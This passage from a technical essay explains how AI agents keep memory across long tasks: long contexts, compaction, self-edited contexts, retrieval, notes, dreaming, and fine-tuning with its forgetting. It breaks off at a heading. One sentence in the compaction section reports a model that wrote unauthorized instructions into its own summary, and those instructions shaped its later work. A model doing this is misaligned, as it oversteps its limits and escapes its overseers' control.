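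GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored much lower beyond 256,000 tokens. At a million tokens, GPT-4.1 averaged below 30% and Gemini 2.5 Flash below 40%, while the open models got almost nothing right. Grok 4.1 stayed above 50% at 2 million. None of the models tested is newer than 2025, so the scores don't show how well the best current models would do.

Fang and colleagues measured how many tokens a model has to go through to gather the evidence for each type of question. Although all the transcripts were 128,000 tokens long, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by more than half as this span grew, from 68.2% at about 540 tokens to 47.3% at 2,040, 36.0% at 3,040 and 25.3% at 11,440. The span may not be the whole explanation, because the questions also differed in kind and there are only four averages.

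Fang and colleagues also replaced the names of the Pokémon and their attributes with codes such as "Item_84". On short transcripts with the real names, GPT-4.1 had combined all the clues correctly 30 to 40% of the time. With codes, nearly every model's score fell to almost zero. Some of the earlier success apparently came from prior knowledge of Pokémon rather than careful reading. An agent at the shop would have no such knowledge of the firm's own customers and product numbers.

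Adding a memory system didn't solve the problem. Fang and colleagues combined one open model with RAG and with three memory systems designed for agents, but for most transcript lengths the model did better when it read the whole transcript. Searches and summaries leave things out, and in this game the answer may depend on every clue. Omissions matter less with a firm's records, since most questions about them don't depend on every line.

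A long record may make an agent worse. Epoch AI points to Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Models sometimes stray from the task and lose large sums well before their context window is full. In ordinary conversations, models can return to earlier mistakes so often that users prefer to start a new chat.

Part of the trouble may come from training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that a model may get worse in long contexts if its developer trains it on short contexts and then serves it with longer ones. The advertised window is the serving length, so it doesn't show how much the model was trained on contexts that long. Patel took the remark as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't fully carry over to long ones, though he admitted he might be reading too much into it.

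Developers can train models on longer tasks, but this slows their research. Epoch AI quotes the AI researcher Noam Brown, who has found it much harder to iterate on experiments when a model takes three hours to respond than when it responds instantly. If one attempt at a task takes weeks, finding out whether a new training method helps takes at least as long.

### What compaction drops

Anthropic says Fable 5 stays focused across "millions of tokens" in long tasks. Its context window holds one million tokens, so a run of that length has to span several contexts. Agents usually move from one context to the next by compaction, which means continuing from a summary of the transcript.

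In mid-2025 Patel described Claude Code as summarizing its context about every 30 minutes, which makes 16 summaries in an eight-hour day. If each summary had a 95% chance of keeping a particular detail, independently of the others, the detail would have a 44% chance of still being there at the end of the day.

Compaction puts some details at more risk than others, including the reasons for past decisions. The faster code that Claude Code had worked out with Patel survived compaction because it was in a file, but the reason for it was only in the conversation, and Claude Code later undid the optimization. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, reports running into the same problem. Suppose the shop's agent finds that checkout runs faster if it loads all the prices at once, even when a customer buys only two items. After compaction, the agent sees code that loads thousands of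 unneeded prices and changes it to load only the ones being bought. A summary of the current state and next steps can easily leave out why the code was written that way, since the reason matters only if somebody later considers changing it. Failed attempts are at risk for the same reason, and an agent that forgets them may try them again.

Compaction can also add material to the context. *Context Language Models*, a September 2026 paper about agents that manage their own contexts, cites a case reported by OpenAI in which a model put unauthorized instructions into its own summary, and these instructions affected its later work.

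### A context that the agent edits

In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) let the model decide at each step what to keep in its context. They first tested existing methods on four simple tasks, with a window of 32,000 tokens and up to 24 times as much input. One task was to remember certain facts word for word, and another was to keep a Sudoku board up to date as a user sent moves. The other two required exact recall of large values and logs. GPT-5.4 lost or made up details of the facts and the board when it relied on automatic summaries. Ordinary coding tools let it save the values and logs to disk, but not remove them from its context afterwards. No existing method was perfect on all four tasks.

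An ordinary agent's context only grows. If *c*ₜ is the context at step *t* and *f*(*c*ₜ) is what the model writes, the next context is *c*ₜ₊₁ = *c*ₜ ⊕ *f*(*c*ₜ), where ⊕ means concatenation. In a context language model, *c*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*c*ₜ), so the model can determine its entire next context. In practice, the program copies the context into a file and gives the model its location. The model can edit the file with ordinary commands, and the program loads the new version before the next step. If the model doesn't edit the file, the context grows as usual.

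Existing models can manage their own context without further training. While working on a mathematical problem, one model kept a scoreboard of its helper agents in its context and updated it 163 times, and the context never grew beyond 8,000 tokens. Another model wrote a small function that replaced old search results with a reference to a progress note, and used it 37 times.

Shao and colleagues compared this method with summaries like those in OpenAI's Codex on three benchmarks. BrowseComp-Plus consists of difficult research questions, TBLite consists of coding tasks, and in EdgeBench, agents improve software for up to 12 hours. Each test either used a window of 32,000 tokens or did not depend on a longer one.

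| Test | Model | Score with summaries | Score with editing | Change in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3.6-27B | about 53 | 59.4 | −21.5% |
| TBLite | Qwen3.6-27B | 67.0 | 73.7 | −9% |
| EdgeBench, ten tasks | Qwen3.6-27B | 42.3 | 44.6 | −59% |
| EdgeBench, ten tasks | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 42.3 | 51.0 | not given |

A window of 32,000 tokens is about a thirtieth of what leading models offer, so the agents had to manage their contexts much more tightly than most users' agents do. In a more realistic test, six agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, with windows of 272,000 tokens, spent more than 24 hours speeding up six connected software packages. For the same money, they achieved a 65% greater speedup with editable contexts than with summaries, measured on other packages that they had not seen.

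Models need skill to edit their own context well. The small model Qwen3.5-9B at first scored 28.8% on BrowseComp-Plus when it edited its own context and 34.7% when it used summaries. Reinforcement learning raised these scores to 42.5% and 42.1%, and the editing version then needed 39% less computation. In one of the recall tasks, written instructions that a model had improved over several rounds also raised accuracy, by up to 35.9 points.

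Edits also add computation, because each token's keys and values depend on everything before it. After a change in the middle of the context, the program normally has to recompute the cache from that point on. If an agent changes a line 10,000 tokens into a 30,000-token context, about 20,000 tokens have to be processed again, and at Fable 5.2's prices a fresh token costs 40 times as much as a cached one. The computation figures in the table include this extra work. Shao and colleagues also tried keeping the old cache entries for all the text that an edit left unchanged. This reduced computation by a further 35% on BrowseComp-Plus, with no loss of accuracy.

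### Long context and the four tests

A context normally lasts for one session. A program can save the KV cache and reload it later, but the cache consists of one model's internal numbers, so a new model release can't use it and has to process the whole transcript from the start.

A long context is most useful for finding information. The agent can use a fact without first suspecting that it exists, because attention compares each new token with everything before it. The agent would never load a rule filed in the wrong folder, but it might notice the same rule anywhere in its context. It is likely to notice a single clear statement, and less likely to find an answer spread over thousands of tokens.

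Corrections are more awkward. If the shop converts its database to dollars in March, an ordinary context will contain both the old rule and the new one, and the agent has to work out each time which applies. An agent that edits its context can delete the old rule, but if the program keeps the old cache entries, those for the text after the deleted rule still carry traces of it. Shao and colleagues suggest that such traces can be useful because they retain past information. Traces of a rule that is now wrong could do harm, though, and accuracy on research questions doesn't show whether they do.

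Models do apply what is in their context to new cases. Patel, for example, found that his co-writing sessions improved after a few paragraphs. Experiments that measure gain, as *Continual Learning Bench* does, could test whether models keep improving after six months of material. The results with coded Pokémon give some reason to doubt that they would. An agent with 13 million tokens of the shop's correspondence in its context would have access to every refund request the owner had ever granted or refused, but might still fail to predict the owner's decision on the next one.

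## Retrieval and written notes as memory

An agent can also keep the shop's correspondence outside its context and load only what a task needs. It can search the original text, or it can write notes for later sessions and read those. Both methods take far less compute than a context of 13 million tokens, and a person can read and correct the text. But the agent has to load the right text, and if it uses notes, it also has to have written down the right things.

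### How retrieval works

In retrieval-augmented generation, which Lewis and colleagues named in a 2020 paper, a program prepares the documents before anyone asks a question. It splits them into passages, often a few hundred tokens long. A neural network called an embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. The model's training moves the vectors of texts with related meanings closer together, so "refund" and "money back" end up near each other although they share no words.

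When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector *q*. The program compares *q* with the vector *p* of each passage, usually by cosine similarity, *q*·*p* / (|*q*||*p*|), which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The program inserts the few highest-scoring passages into the context, and the language model answers as if the user had pasted them in.

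The shop's 13 million tokens would make 26,000 passages of 500 tokens each. Loading the best five adds 2,500 tokens and costs two cents at Fable 5.2's price, compared with $104 to read everything.

Ranking passages by resemblance can miss ones that matter but don't resemble the question. Suppose a customer orders a teapot on June 1 and returns it 38 days later. The agent searches with the question "This order came back after 38 days. Should we refund it?" For simplicity, let each vector have only two numbers, the first high for text about refunds and the second high for text about transport. The question's vector is (0.9, 0.2).

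| Passage | Vector | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "Customers may return goods within 30 days of delivery." | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.99 |
| "Refunds go to the card used for payment." | (0.8, 0.0) | 0.98 |
| "Flooding closed the Leeds depot from June 3 to 17." | (0.0, 0.9) | 0.22 |

If the program loads the best two passages, the agent will probably refuse the refund, because 38 days is more than 30. But the teapot traveled through Leeds and can't have arrived before June 18, so the customer returned it within 21 days of delivery. A better embedding model would hardly help, because the flood matters only because of the parcel's route, which isn't in the question.

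### A limit of embeddings

The length of embedding vectors also limits which passages a search can return together, whatever the passages mean. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that for vectors of any fixed length, a large enough store contains combinations of passages that no question can bring to the top together. Suppose each vector is a single number, three passages have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the search ranks them by multiplying each by the question's number. A question with a positive number puts 3 and 2 on top, and one with a negative number puts 1 and 2 on top, but no question ranks both 1 and 3 above 2. Longer vectors allow more combinations, but *n* passages form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and the number of larger groups grows even faster.

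To estimate the best case, Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the right answers instead of computing them from text. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that vectors of 1,024 numbers could return every possible pair from about 4 million documents. The shop's 26,000 passages are well below that limit.

Real embedding models fail much sooner, because they have to place text they have never seen. The same researchers wrote 50,000 simple texts about what different people like, and asked questions such as "Who likes quokkas?" Each question had two right texts, and the questions covered nearly every pair among 46 of the texts. Leading embedding models got fewer than 20% of the right texts into their top 100 results, while keyword search got more than 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when it could read the 46 texts. Keyword search did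 well because the questions repeated the exact words of the answers, but it would do no better than embeddings at finding the flood.

### Searching in steps

An agent can search more than once. It could read the 30-day rule, notice that the period starts at delivery, and open the order record. Suppose the record shows that the parcel left for the Leeds depot on June 2 but gives no delivery date. The agent then searches for "Leeds depot June" and finds the passage about the flood. Because each search uses words from the previous result, that passage only has to resemble one of the searches. This takes more calls to the model, and it still fails if the agent doesn't check when the teapot arrived.

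Kumar (2026) argues in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, a post on the blog of the company Hatchery, that an agent needs no memory system beyond searching its own event logs. Kumar reports that an agent that does this gets the best results on all the major memory benchmarks, and that the results improve with stronger models. The argument for logs is that an agent has to guess what will matter later when it writes a summary, but can search a full record once it knows the question.

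A developer who writes as theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, reports the opposite experience. Agents with search access to their old transcripts did no better on software tasks when they had other sources of context. This report carries some weight because theahura's company had built a product on the belief that transcripts were valuable. The two reports conflict less than they seem to. Memory benchmarks mostly test recall of events from earlier sessions, which the log records. In software work, much of what an earlier session achieved is already in the code, tests and documentation. Reasons for earlier decisions that nobody put in the code would exist only in the transcript, but perhaps theahura's tasks seldom depended on them.

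Search also has to happen at the right moment. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes a result from Continual-ARC, a benchmark of puzzles that come back later. One agent framework had worked out and stored a rule for every recurring puzzle, but it picked six memory entries before it saw each task. Puzzles came back 154 times when the right rule was in memory, and the agent received that rule only 40 times (26%).

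### What to write down

A log preserves what happened, but the agent has to work out the lesson again each time it reads the log. A note saves that work if the agent wrote down the right lesson.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is a fixed procedure for writing such notes. After each task, a language model reads the transcript and judges whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. It then extracts up to three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some advice. The items describe strategies to repeat if the agent succeeded, or mistakes to avoid if it failed. For a later task, the program compares embeddings to find the most similar earlier task and loads its items. The advice should be general enough to transfer. For example, "check for further pages before concluding that an order doesn't exist" is more useful than "click the second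 button" because it helps on most shopping sites instead of one page.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether notes from past tasks help an agent on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of ordinary websites. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 40.5% of the tasks without memory and 48.8% with it. On the shopping tasks, it scored 46.5% when it learned only from successes and 49.7% when it also learned from failures. Loading notes from more past tasks lowered the score, to about 44% with four. The model itself judges which tasks succeeded, so a wrong judgment can lead it to record a mistake as advice.

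Newer models need less of a procedure. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) describes experiments on how Claude models keep and use notes. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, explains an experiment that used the database task in *Continual Learning Bench*. Claude answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each question, it learns the correct answer and may write a note. Each question starts a new session, and only a folder of notes carries over.

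Sonnet 4.6 left untested guesses about why its answers were wrong, scattered across files. Opus 4.7 gathered its notes into one reference document and began marking which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 labeled an answer as confirmed once the grader accepted it. Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole cycle of recording a failure, proposing a cause, testing it, and writing down a rule with the evidence for it.

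An agent reading a note in a later session can't tell a guess from a fact unless the note distinguishes them. If the agent at the shop writes "prices are in cents" after looking at one row, it is passing on a guess. If it writes "prices are in cents; compared with 20 shelf prices on Monday", the agent in the next session knows how far to trust the rule and how to check it again.

How much a better model gains from notes depends on how much of the task it can already do without them. Park (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기*, a summary on a Korean developer forum, reports that memory raised Opus 5's average reward from 0.564 to about 0.82, a gain of roughly 0.26. Opus 5.5 rose from 0.655 to 0.838 and Sonnet 5.5 from 0.644 to 0.833, gains of 0.18 and 0.19. The newest models scored slightly higher with memory but gained less from it, since they already did better without it. In the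 card game Slay the Spire, however, Anthropic found that a file memory improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's, according to the blog monkfrom.earth.

Instructions about notes helped the older models most. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, and its score almost doubled when Anthropic told it to read them first and to test its guesses. Sonnet 5 read its notes nine times out of ten without a reminder. But when Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures, both lost most of the benefit of having a memory. This fits the ReasoningBank result that failures were useful in addition to successes.

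Anthropic also compared the notes that two models took while playing the video game Pokémon Red. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus one at the top level, and had won four badges. Sonnet 3.7 wrote a file for every battle, every item and every character it met. Most of these files soon went out of date, and it spent more and more time maintaining them. At one point it took 17 steps to create six files and delete nine, without moving in the game.

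Fable 5 wrote down only what the screen would not show it later, such as plans, routes and rules it had worked out. It didn't record its money or position, which it could see on every turn. This is a good rule for the shop as well. The agent can look up today's stock level at any time, so its notes should cover what it can't look up, such as why the owner stopped selling to a particular wholesaler. The badge count is weaker evidence for this rule than it appears, because Fable 5 is a much better model than Sonnet 3.7 and would probably have got further even without notes.

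One of Fable 5's own notes also shows how easily an agent can record a guess as a rule. After seven balls in a row failed to catch a Magikarp, Fable 5 changed the rhythm of its button presses and succeeded at once. It then wrote that it should change the rhythm after three or more failures. In this game an ordinary ball catches even a healthy Magikarp about one time in three, and the rhythm doesn't improve those odds. One success is hardly evidence that the change helped, but a later session would find only the rule and the remark that it had worked immediately.

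### When to read a note

The agent can load a note at the start of every session or look it up when it seems relevant. Loading it at the start means the agent can't overlook it and doesn't need to know it exists. But the note then takes up space in every session, and any error in it enters every session too. So only a small amount of text can be loaded this way, and Anthropic advises developers to look for the smallest set of informative tokens that will produce the result they want.

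Agents usually combine several layers. Anthropic's article describes four:

- transcripts, the full record, which the agent can search to check what really happened;
- notes, the observations, rules and plans that the agent chose to save;
- a wiki, whose pages collect what the agent knows about a topic and link to related pages;
- a short text that the program supplies at the start of each session.

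The short text works best as an index. For the shop, it might contain the line "Prices and currencies: see database notes", and that file would hold the rule about cents, the evidence for it and the exception for yen. The line takes up a dozen tokens per session, and the agent reads the file only when it handles money.

Microsoft's *Memora* applies a similar idea to search. It gives each memory a label of six to eight words describing its main subject and stores the details separately. The program can then match a question against the label instead of a paragraph full of names and dates. But the label reflects what its author thought the memory was about. For example, "Leeds depot closed by flooding in June" is an accurate label for the missing passage, but a question about refunds would still not match it.

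### Reviewing notes between sessions

An agent busy with a task has little time to organize what it knows. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), from the company Letta and UC Berkeley, proposed in *Sleep-time Compute* that agents should do this work while nobody is waiting. Normally a model receives a context *c* and a question *q* together and uses up to *B* tokens of reasoning to reach an answer *a*, written *T*_B(*q*, *c*) → *a*. With sleep-time compute, the model turns the context into a more useful one, *S*(*c*) → *c*′, before any question arrives. It then answers from the new context with a smaller budget *b*, written *T*_b(*q*, *c*′) → *a*.

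At the shop, the agent could go through the open orders overnight, combine the depot closures with the routes, and write down when each return period ends. The next morning, it could answer the question about the teapot with one lookup. It would have connected the flood to the order before anyone asked about a refund, a connection that a similarity search missed.

Lin and colleagues tested this by splitting math problems into a background and a question. The models reached the same accuracy with about a fifth as much computation at question time. When ten questions shared one background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5. This figure treats tokens at question time as ten times as expensive, because a user is waiting for them. The method worked best when the question was easy to predict from the background.

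Dreaming applies the same idea to an agent's notes. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had added dreaming to Claude Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents. Between sessions, an agent reviews recent events, looks for recurring mistakes and picks out what is worth keeping. OpenAI also shipped a version, and *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) credits Nous Research's Hermes Agent with doing it first.

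In Anthropic's Pokémon experiment, dreaming corrected a wrong note. Claude had to cross a mountain from west to east, and a ledge near the western entrance sent players back down the road they had come from. Claude used a building near the pass as a landmark but wrongly noted that it was on the eastern side. Claude therefore believed it had already crossed the mountain, walked on and fell off the ledge. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic then continued the game in two ways. With the uncorrected note, Claude fell three times and never reached the next city. In the other version, a dreaming session compared the notes with the transcript, found the error and rewrote the note. Claude then walked back to the mountain and reached the city.

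This is one case, so it doesn't show how often dreaming catches errors. Dreaming worked here because the transcript contained the correct information. Suppose the shop's agent had inferred its rule from the espresso machine alone. The transcript would contain one row with the number 1999, which fits the wrong rule, so reviewing it would reveal nothing to correct. The dreaming agent would have to query the database again or ask somebody to find the error.

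Dreaming can also build a wiki. Anthropic tried this on about 350,000 internal files (420 million tokens) from Stainless, a software company it had bought. Agents running Opus 5 read the files, wrote linked pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the originals. Anthropic then scored answers to 25 questions by the share of grading criteria they met. With the wiki alone, the score rose from 13% after two dreaming sessions to 48% after 128. Search alone scored 53%. Using both scored 61% and took about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than search alone.

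An improvement of eight points on 25 questions is promising but could easily be smaller on another set. Building the wiki also took 128 sessions. If each used 500,000 tokens, the total would be 64 million, and it would take 3,200 questions to save that many tokens by using the wiki. A large firm might well ask that many, but pages about changing facts would need further sessions in the meantime.

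The wiki helped most when an answer depended on several documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required information from multiple files, Claude scored 87% with the wiki and 73% with search alone. The wiki showed no clear benefit on another legal task, where one search usually found the answer in a single file. In one case the wiki grew to 203 KB, larger than the 115 KB of documents it was meant to condense.

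How the agents organized the wiki also mattered. In a simulated company purchase, several agents wrote contract terms into one shared table and overwrote each other's entries. The resulting brief covered 41 of 57 required facts. Claude reviewed the failure and revised the instructions so that a single agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word. The next brief covered more of the facts.

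Kumar reports that dreaming adds nothing over searching the logs when the model is strong. Anthropic's tests suggest this is likely to hold when the answer is a single statement, which a strong model can find as easily in a log as in a wiki. If the answer takes 20 statements from 20 files, it saves effort to collect them once rather than for each question. Kumar's company and Anthropic both sell tools for agents, so each has an interest in the result. The wiki experiments measure how well Claude organizes documents that other people wrote, which is only part of learning from its own experience.

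### When the facts change

A note that was correct when written can become harmful after the facts change. Bronsdon's agent reported that a vendor's approval was still pending a week after Bronsdon had cleared it. Without a memory, the agent would have had to check the approval's current status.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, measured how much damage outdated notes can do. In their main test, a program chooses how to use a tool, and the right choice depends on a hidden rule. The program records what works, but then the rule reverses and the recorded choices become wrong. Over 50 runs, the program succeeded after the reversal 21.0% of the time with a memory that only added entries, 30.9% with no memory, and 95.0% with a memory that withdrew contradicted entries. The results were nearly the same when the program worked on real files.

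Zhou and colleagues also state that memory does more harm than good if *ξη* > *b*, where *ξ* is the chance that the agent retrieves an outdated note, *η* is the chance that it then follows the note, and *b* is the benefit of the notes that are still correct. For example, suppose the shop's agent retrieves the old rule about cents in 80% of revenue reports and follows it in half of those. The old rule will make at least 40% of the reports wrong, so the agent's other notes would have to prevent errors in more than 40% of reports for memory to help overall.

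The proposed remedy stores each observation as a key, which identifies what the observation is about, and a value. In the shop, the key might be "unit of stored prices" and the value "cents". Two notes conflict if they have the same key but different values. The program counts how often new evidence supports a note (*s*) and contradicts it (*f*), and estimates the note's reliability as (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2). It withdraws the note if the estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations.

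That rule alone would be slow, because a note with ten confirmations would stay in use until the 25th contradiction brought it down to 11/37, or 0.297. The program therefore also withdraws a note if its recent success rate drops below 0.34. If the recent record covers three outcomes, two contradictions are enough. The agent no longer retrieves a withdrawn note, but the note stays in an archive where a person can inspect it. If the old rule comes back into force, new evidence can restore the note.

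The simpler method of overwriting the old value also scored 21.0% in this test. It saved only successful choices. After the reversal, the agent kept following the old entry and failing, so it rarely had a success to save. On another benchmark, where each new fact is stated outright, overwriting worked as well as the full method.

These numbers show how outdated entries affect fixed programs, which the main tests used in place of a language model. A real agent might notice that its revenue figure looks absurd, or it might trust an old note even more readily. The programs were also given the keys, so they didn't have to work out which notes were about the same thing. At the shop, one note might read "divide by 100 in revenue reports" and a newer one "March migration moved the price table to decimals". These notes conflict but share hardly any words, so connecting them takes judgment that the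 experiment didn't test.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works, most of them from 2023 to 2026, and found more work on accumulating and retrieving information than on controlling it, recovering from errors or discarding it. It describes the ability to roll back a bad memory as the rarest. The paper presents its collection as a map of the field rather than a full count, so the imbalance is only a broad impression.

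Information is difficult to delete from an agent's memory because it may have been copied from one text to another. If a customer asks a shop to erase an address, the agent can delete the note that contains it. But a dreaming session may have copied the address into a wiki page, and a summary of that page may load at the start of every session. To find these copies, the agent has to know which texts came from which. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes part of a solution, an audit log that traces each memory to the agent and session that wrote it and lets a developer roll back changes. Rolling back a note does not undo what the agent did while relying on it, so if the agent sent customers the wrong refund, somebody still has to write to them.

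### A convention and an editor's taste

Whether written notes can pass on a skill depends on the skill. Patel's saxophone analogy implies that they can't, but only one of the two examples that come up most often supports this.

A note can state the database convention in full and include the evidence for it. A new agent can then test the convention against a known price before relying on it, and replace the note if the test fails. Training the convention into the model's weights would only add a copy that is harder to correct.

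Patel's video editor is a harder case for written notes. The editor might qualify the rule about cutting long pauses with "unless the guest is about to admit something", then "but not if the audience can already guess what". Each exception is true and helps a little. But the editor is reacting to the guest's face, the pace of the last few minutes and what regular viewers have heard before. The editor may not know which of these decided a particular cut, and a note can contain only reasons that somebody has identified.

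Examples can show some of what rules leave out. The agent could store several hundred clips, each before and after the editor's changes, and load a few that resemble the current one. But the right examples are hard to find. An embedding search for a clip about computer chips will probably return other clips about computer chips, even when the most useful example is a silence in an interview about a divorce. The agent would need to label past cuts by what made them work, which requires some of the taste it is trying to learn.

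A researcher could test how well an agent reproduces an editor's decisions from written rules and stored examples by holding back 100 of the editor's past decisions. One agent would predict them from the written rules alone, and another could also search the archive of clips. Because editors don't always agree with themselves, the editor would decide the same 100 cuts again some months later. If the agent with the archive matched the original cuts about as often as the editor's second decisions did, text and examples would have been enough for this job, even though nobody could write the editor's taste down as rules.

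## Learning by changing the model's weights

Training may be able to pass on a skill that nobody can fully write down, such as a video editor's taste. It uses examples of good work to adjust the weights until the model produces similar work. A lesson stored this way takes up no space in the context, and the agent doesn't have to search for it. But every change to the weights can damage something the model already does well, and one user's work provides very little training data.

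### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on new data. The training program computes a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model does on the new examples. For a language model, this is usually the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The program then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For weights *w*, loss *L* and step size *η*, one step of gradient descent is *w* ← *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*). Fine-tuning may take hundreds or thousands of these steps.

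Nothing in this procedure protects what the model learned from earlier data. Suppose the shop uses a tiny model with two weights to predict how many days a parcel will take. The prediction is *w*₁ for a domestic parcel and *w*₁ + *w*₂ for a parcel sent abroad. Training on parcels sent abroad, which take 8 days, has set both weights to 4. The shop then trains the model on domestic parcels, which take 2 days. The model predicts 4 days for them, so the domestic loss, (*w*₁ − 2)², is 4. With a step size of 0.25, the first step lowers *w*₁ to 3 and the domestic loss to 1. But it also lowers the prediction for parcels abroad from 8 days to 7, which raises the loss on those parcels from 0 to 1. When *w*₁ reaches 2, the domestic predictions are perfect, but the model predicts 6 days for parcels abroad, 2 days too few.

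The model could have fit both tasks, since *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = 6 work for all the parcels. Gradient descent didn't find this solution because domestic parcels don't use *w*₂, so their gradient for it is zero. If the shop had mixed some of the old parcels into the new data, *w*₂ would have risen as *w*₁ fell. Researchers call this remedy replay. It works, but *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the amount of data to replay grows as the model learns more.

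In a language model, many weights help with many kinds of text, so new training easily changes weights that older abilities depend on. This causes catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) states that networks tend to forget "quickly and drastically" when they learn something new.

A popular way to limit the damage is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In place of a weight matrix *W*, the model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* might contain 131,000 between them. Removing the addition restores the original model exactly, but while the model uses it, the addition affects answers on every subject, so the model can still forget.

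### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose its plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Unlike forgetting, which hurts performance on old tasks, loss of plasticity makes a network do badly on new tasks, even after plenty of training on them.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image-recognition networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The networks got up to 88% of the test images right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse, even though the tasks had not become harder. In another experiment, a simulated ant improved at walking for about 3 million steps and then got steadily worse. After 20 million steps it failed every time, although its surroundings had not changed.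 Most of the network's units had gone dormant, meaning that they no longer contributed to its output.

Dohare and colleagues fixed this with continual backpropagation, which adds occasional resets to ordinary gradient descent. The program tracks how much each unit contributes to the units after it. A reset gives the least useful unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the change doesn't disturb what the network already does. In a layer of 512 units, one reset every 200 steps was enough. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn, apparently indefinitely.

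Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a co-author of that work, has since made the much larger claim that forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. He said this in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, alongside Javed, a former student with whom he has now founded a company, Oak Lab. In 2021, *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, by Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton, had called forgetting a severe and poorly understood hindrance.

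The published experiments support a narrower claim, about loss of plasticity rather than forgetting. Dohare and colleagues treat these as different problems, and in one of their main experiments they kept training the network on the old classes so that forgetting would not affect the result. In the slide deck *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Sutton and Dohare say that deep learning "does not work" for continual learning, and explain that they mean learning slows down, eventually to a very low level, which is again a loss of plasticity. Resetting an idle unit makes room for new knowledge without harming the old, but gradient descent can still change the units that are in use. In the parcel example, every prediction uses *w*₁, so continual backpropagation would have no reason to reset it, and training on domestic parcels would still spoil the predictions for parcels abroad.

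None of the experiments involved a language model, because a systematic study would need many training runs that each cost millions of dollars. Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss may not appear over a small number of tasks. Forgetting is the more urgent problem for an agent that trains once a month, since a single round of training can cause it.

### One person's data

Gradient updates need far more examples than one user supplies. The model behind Cursor's suggestions gets enough by learning the same thing from all users. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* reports that the model learns from over 400 million requests a day.

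One user's data is also narrow. In ordinary training, each batch of examples covers many subjects. If a legal document would change the weights in a way that harms the model's French, French text in the same batch counteracts that change. When the model is trained on the shop owner's sentence "we store prices in cents", no other examples counteract harmful changes. Many different changes to the weights would make that sentence more likely, including one that would make the model write "cents" after every price. The sentence alone doesn't contain enough information to distinguish good changes from bad ones, and training on it more often only makes the change larger. A model that reads the same sentence in its context can interpret it using everything it has already learned about prices and databases, without any change to its weights.

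Lin and colleagues tested this situation with 1,000 trivia facts. The model learned them one at a time, from batches containing only rewordings of a single fact. Within a thousand steps, both full fine-tuning and LoRA had badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

A transcript of a whole session provides more text, but little of it is worth learning. If the program trains the model to predict all 200,000 tokens of Monday's transcript, only a dozen of them, or 0.006%, record the unit of the prices. The rest are file listings, error messages and the agent's failed first attempt. Patel similarly argues that people get better at a job by keeping a handful of insights, not by memorizing each day. Even a model that could recite the transcript might not apply the rule about cents when it writes a revenue report.

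In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model learns from raw text. They collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. The articles totaled about 200,000 tokens, the same length as Monday's transcript. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights in three ways, and gave a copy without this training the right article for each question. Some questions were indirect, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025.

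| Method | Fully correct answers | Accuracy on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Training on questions and answers about the articles | 80% | 80% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, right article in context | 91% | 100% |

The model learned very little usable information from the articles themselves. It did far better with questions and answers, but somebody had to write those first, and they were about five times as long as the articles. No training method beat an untrained model given the right article, though a real search would not always find that article.

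### On-policy self-distillation

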